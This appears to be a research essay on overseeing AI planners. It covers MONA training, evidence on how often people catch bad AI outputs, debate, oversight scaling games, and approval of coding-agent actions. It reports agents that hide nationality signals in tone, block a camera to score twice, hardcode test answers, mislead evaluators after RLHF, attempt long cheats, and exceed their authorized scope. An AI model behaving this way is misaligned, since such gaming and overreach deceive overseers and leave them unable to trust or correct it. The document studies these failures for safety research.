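The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, although the monitor almost never penalised either of them. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, one applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent's summary mentioned her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the application described her as English but was otherwise identical, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The researchers confirmed the cause by switching nationalities in the applications, which greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but barely changed the MONA agent's.

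Vetting fails here because someone reading either summary alone would see a reasonable comment on the teacher's finances. MONA avoided this failure, but its agent gave up as much as 0.6 points per decision out of a possible 1. The researchers wanted the lower score in this case, but a developer who saw only the scores would have chosen the ordinary agent.

The monitor contributed less to the hiding of signals than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid its signals. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

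The third environment was a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, but it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. They calculated approval from how well a player who behaved as intended would do from each position. In some runs, they added random errors to imitate a poor overseer.

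Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data the DeepMind team had released for a neural network playing this game. He did not repeat the full training.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected a network that already blocked the camera every time, in about as many steps as training a new one took. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping an agent from discovering the trick. But the approval in that test came from an exact calculation of the right behaviour, which no ministry could supply for a malaria programme.

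The researchers had to design these environments carefully to make the hacks appear. In the coding task, they told the model it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise performed too well for training to improve it. They also built an auction in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. Agents given ordinary training never settled on collusion, so the researchers could not use the auction to test whether MONA prevents it.

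### Where the approval comes from

Trying to improve approval by checking what each step leads to is dangerous, as the loan experiment shows. In one version, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because summaries that did so led the copy to more profitable decisions.

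Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval roughly by safety. The safest overseer imagines finishing the job herself and approves only steps that would help her do it. This is very restrictive because she must be able to do the whole job. In their main experiments, the overseer judged how useful a step looked, assuming the agent would carry on. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice that a summary hinted at nationality, expect it to earn a high score and bid its price up. She would then approve the summary without knowing why its price was high. If she waited for the real outcome and rewarded every step accordingly, the method would be the same as ordinary training.

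This restricts the use of trials, one of the best ways to check a plan. The ministry could still try a programme in a few villages and cancel it if it failed. But if the ministry used the trial's results to reward the agent's earlier steps, the agent would again gain from arranging trials that looked successful.

A person also cannot rate every step of a long training run, so developers will probably want a model to do it. Heath replaced the exact approval in the grid game with simple models that had learned to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. His best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and did neither the rest of the time. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version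 once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

### When one step is enough

MONA limits what training can select, which weakens selection for plans that exploit the checker. Suppose a malaria programme has five steps with 20 options each, which makes 3.2 million possible programmes. Ordinary training can favour any combination that earns a high reward, including one whose harm officials would notice only if they saw how the five steps fitted together. MONA compares the 20 options for one step at a time and rewards each according to how good it looks. An option earns no extra reward for completing a harmful combination, although the agent might still choose that combination by chance.

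But if officials overrate one harmful option among the 20, MONA will train the system to favour it. In the coding environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This took only one step, so the researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage it. Flattery by language models is also single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent.

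MONA's protection therefore depends heavily on the size of a step. If the ministry's planner writes a complete malaria programme and officials rate it, the programme is one step, and MONA offers no more protection than training on officials' approval. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately, and to keep it safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage. The ministry could follow this advice for a spraying campaign by approving one district at a time. Doing so would be much harder for a gene drive, because the release is a single, perhaps irreversible step.

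On AXRP, Lindner argued that shorter steps still help because they give a model fewer ways to trick its overseer. They also keep the model closer to situations that people understand, whereas a long series of slightly odd actions can lead to situations that people can no longer judge. This is plausible, but it assumes that people can judge a step without knowing the rest of the plan.

Filan raised an objection from Ngo to that assumption. Suppose an AI is writing a book and an overseer rates its first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. She might picture a bestseller and fail to notice that the book will be propaganda for AI. Her approval would then reward the first step of a harmful plan, even though training optimized only one paragraph at a time. MONA's protection therefore depends on the overseer correctly predicting where the steps she rates highly will lead, though she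 doesn't need to predict everything.

As with the counterfactual oracle, training might leave the agent with a hidden goal, which it could still pursue by planning a multi-step hack.

### Good plans that nobody can judge

In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move, because an expert overseer would have rated it badly. Missing such moves would be purely a loss in Go, since the rules define winning exactly. But if officials running a malaria programme were given a high-scoring plan they couldn't understand, it might be brilliant or it might exploit a mistake in the scoring, and they may be unable to tell which.

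MONA gives up both kinds of plan. Officials who could not follow the case for a gene drive would rate it low, and the agent would learn to recommend something else, perhaps better spraying. If the gene drive would have saved many more lives, people would die unnecessarily. MONA therefore trains the agent away from plans that depend on things its checkers don't know. This does not answer Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently powerful plan must depend on such things.

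A MONA agent can still outperform the people who judge it. The researchers prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each possible step, choosing the best step every time gives results at least as good as the expert's own. The agent might also consider options the expert would never have thought of, so MONA benefits whenever good steps are easier to recognise than to invent, as Christiano believes they usually are. The agent could explain an unfamiliar step before people rated it. This would let through more good ideas, but a persuasive explanation would give the agent another way to mislead them within a single step.

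The DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and that its consequences were limited, so better monitoring should come first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable, because ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade that monitor.

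More recent evidence makes the case for MONA somewhat more pressing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that leading AI companies have since reported reward hacking in the training of their products. Agents have also attempted longer hacks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming jobs, agents tried to cheat at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited. Several attempts took more than 30 steps, and attempts used 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task.

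None of those attempts earned a reward, so they do not show that current graders are easy to fool. But if one succeeded during ordinary training, the reward would reinforce every step in the sequence, including early ones that looked harmless. Under MONA, those early steps would earn only the reward an overseer thought they deserved.

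## How well people catch bad outputs: experiments and approval prompts in use

MONA works only if its overseers can tell good steps from bad ones, and every design that ends with a person's approval has a similar weakness. The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing does not settle how often people miss faults. Researchers have measured this by giving people AI outputs, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept.

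### Checking without help

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rate videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors among its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each one. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Reviewers who performed like those experts would make a poor filter if bad outputs were rare. Suppose officials with the same accuracy reviewed 1,000 proposed malaria programmes, 10 of them harmful. They would reject about four of the harmful programmes and 99 of the sound ones, so about 96% of their rejections would be mistakes. Officials who discovered this might start to distrust their own objections.

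The experts who noticed a problem often left their own rating of the video unchanged. That may have been sensible, since the rating could already have been right. But a ministry's officials would have to reject the outputs they doubted.

Checking is harder when the AI argues for its answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, questioned an AI adviser over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The adviser argued for a side the researchers had picked at random and cited references.

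| Person's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued against it. An adviser that disagreed with them changed their minds 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. Overall the adviser did not help, and accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

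### Training a model to be convincing

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training an AI on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people like, usually as predicted by a second model trained on people's ratings.

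The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

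| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the model's answers were barely more accurate, if at all. In the first reading experiment, evaluators then chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

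The programming results show how this can happen. The students typically wrote a few simple tests. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test, but some from the trained model passed every test a student wrote. In one example, a student wrongly accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58% but failed the student's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote more varied tests for them, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

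When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its mistakes misled people far less often. This fits the idea of selection against the checker, because the earlier training had favoured errors that simple tests and quick readings miss.

Aaryan Chandna and two colleagues re-ran part of the experiment and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the reading task, the model that gave the rewards was not given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training received passages cut so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could mainly teach it to sound convincing.

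Chandna's team fixed these problems and switched to a newer model that could read longer passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When the team withheld the same information from the newer model, it learned very little, but its accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose. The missing information therefore does not fully explain the earlier loss of accuracy.

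They tested only one of the two reading setups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that rewarding a model for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. Their findings make the 2024 experiment weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But evaluators who had the passage in front of them still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. The faulty setup also resembles a case that matters for planning, in which neither the planner nor the people rating it have the facts needed to tell whether a programme works.

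### Help for the checker

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an error-prone language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the model alone or people working without it.

Recent evidence from legal work is also encouraging. When somebody does not respond to a lawsuit, such as one over a debt, a court can issue a default judgment against them if the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers using an AI that cited the documents to support its findings made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the last payment date and the time limit for suing. They also took 24% to 34% less time.

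A citation saves the reviewer from searching a long file, because she can go straight to the passage and check whether it supports the claim. Officials could use citations in the same way to confirm that a district has the 10,000 nets a malaria programme assumes. But a citation can't help them find a side effect that none of the documents mention.

An AI critic might find such a side effect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Checking an invented problem takes time, and a checker who sees too many of them may start to ignore the critic.

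Debate gives the checker two AI advisers that argue for opposite answers and can point out each other's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates on the same COVID-19 claims. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas it fell slightly when they heard a single adviser. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Sceptics also did somewhat better with debate, but the difference of 4.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

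Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities they gave, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Lower scores are better, and the score after hearing one adviser was worse than the 0.25 people would get by always answering 50%.

This comparison somewhat favours debate, because one of the two debaters always argued for the truth, while the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A ministry using debate to compare two malaria programmes could not be sure that one debater was arguing for the truth, because both might overlook the same fault. Even after a debate, people gave the wrong answer in 30% of cases.

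*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested harder questions, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, and from 50.6% to 58.4% on related subtopics. The researchers describe the second rise as a transfer of the benefit, but its p-value was 1.0, so it provides no evidence of a real effect.

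A ministry might use a weaker, trusted AI to judge the debates and save officials' time. In the same experiments, weaker models' results ranged from significant improvements in accuracy to declines. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for humans. Whether an AI can replace the human judge seems to depend on the model and the subject.

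### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how the success of these methods changes as the gap in ability grows.

They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, where the chance that the Guard wins is

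P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's. If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance. If the Guard is 400 points behind, its chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Each model had separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating, which came from a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off when extra ability no longer helped. As models improve, oversight gets easier if the Guard's skill rises faster than Houdini's, and harder if it rises more slowly.

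| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a fictional scenario | 9.4% |

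A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time in Debate, which helps make its result look much better than those of the other games. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to checking a plan, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. When a program did work, a stronger Houdini's fault was no more likely to fool the Guard, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

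The estimates in the table assume that people can use a chain of Guards, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. The method works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard starts 400 points ahead of an equally able Houdini. Against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher than its own, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. Adding one intermediate model splits that gap into two steps. The Guard is then 200 points ahead at each step and has a 76% chance of winning it. The chance of winning both is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. A third step would lower the total to about 56%, because it adds another chance to fail.

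A chain of checks does not help in every game. If the Guard has no head start, a single check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6%.

No people took part in these games, so the figures do not measure how often an official would catch a fault. The researchers also had to instruct the models to be deceptive, and many of the faults hidden in the code would have been obvious to a person. But the estimated success rates generally fell as Houdini became more capable, so checks that work on today's planners may not work on much stronger ones.

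### How people answer permission requests

In everyday use, people approve 97% of the coding agent Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

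Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some of these commands in advance.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who catches every dangerous request and allows the rest will approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

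Other figures suggest that people do pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that many users don't approve plans automatically, but it doesn't measure how well they find faults, because they may reject a plan when they just want something different.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Greek Courier's copy of the report, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of this difference may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

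Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run, even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

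An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those, so both caught 137. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding human review of every command would still have let 110 through. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch.

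These results probably understate what a careful user can do. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the work. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have used the automated check by default instead of asking the user about each action.

Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

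The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic reported in the earlier post that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than users wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems already in use.

### Approving a plan and making sure the agent follows it

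In 2026, AI agents sometimes exceeded the scope their users had authorized, so an agent may not follow a plan its user has approved. Vetting the plan does not prevent harm that arises this way.

Suppose 1% of the plans a ministry approves are harmful, and the agent departs from 2% of the others in a way that causes harm. The total chance of harm is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

Perfect vetting would reduce this from about 3% to 2%. Reducing it further would require someone to compare the agent's actions with the plan.

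Some departures from a plan are hard to recognise because the plan was incomplete. If officials approve a plan to "move spare nets to the northern province", the agent has to decide which nets are spare. It could take nets a hospital was keeping for the rainy season without breaking any explicit instruction. A more detailed plan would reduce this problem but take longer to read.

Officials could also approve each action as it comes up, but that again means a long series of permission requests. Or they could inspect the finished work, which helps only if they can still undo a mistake.

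### When there is more work than people can review

Programmers usually inspect finished work through pull requests, proposed changes to a shared program that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

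The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The table converts these percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests the company received in early 2025.

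| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as much work as before, but the amount nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

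As with permission requests, a reviewer who approves something without comment isn't necessarily careless, since good work may not need a comment. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable changes by the same developers, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

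He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they warn that their measures could miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied only one company, which had unusually good conditions for using AI. Its experience still shows that an organisation can keep human review while people check a shrinking share of the work. The same could easily happen at a ministry that asked its planner for three times as many local malaria programmes.

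### How far the results apply to long plans

None of these experiments asked people to vet a plan that would take months to carry out. The closest evidence is the 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans, but Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved.

Officials vetting a malaria programme would have some advantages over the people in these studies. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes to judge passages of roughly 3,800 words (about 5,000 tokens). At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, they could have read about a fifth of a passage. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could do the task with enough time. A ministry can spend weeks on a programme, consult entomologists and run trials. If it approves only one programme a year, its officials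 should also be less prone to the fatigue that builds up over 50 permission requests.

In other ways, these studies made checking easier than it would be for a real plan. The passage contained the answer to each reading question, and anyone could run the programs. Researchers could count mistakes only because they knew the right answers or had planted the faults themselves. Nobody has a list of correct answers about the long-term effects of a gene drive, so experiments like these provide very little evidence about faults that no current expert would recognise.

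Experiments also tend to include far more bad outputs than people would meet in practice. An official who has seen only sound programmes for five years may see less reason to read the next one carefully than an evaluator who expects about half the answers to be wrong.

A longer plan can also contain more faults, which makes it easier to reject but harder to repair. Suppose a malaria programme has five separate faults and officials have a 44% chance of noticing each one, the same rate as the experts who checked the teaching ratings. They have about a 94% chance of finding at least one, so they will probably reject the programme if their rule is to reject any plan in which they find a fault. If they fix the faults they find and approve the rest of the plan, an average of 2.8 faults will remain.

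That calculation assumes officials can find each fault by checking one step at a time. In a long plan, the worst fault may come from two steps that are safe separately, such as moving both the nets and the spraying teams out of the same province. The experiments on ratings, factual claims and short programs don't show how often people would notice a fault of this kind.
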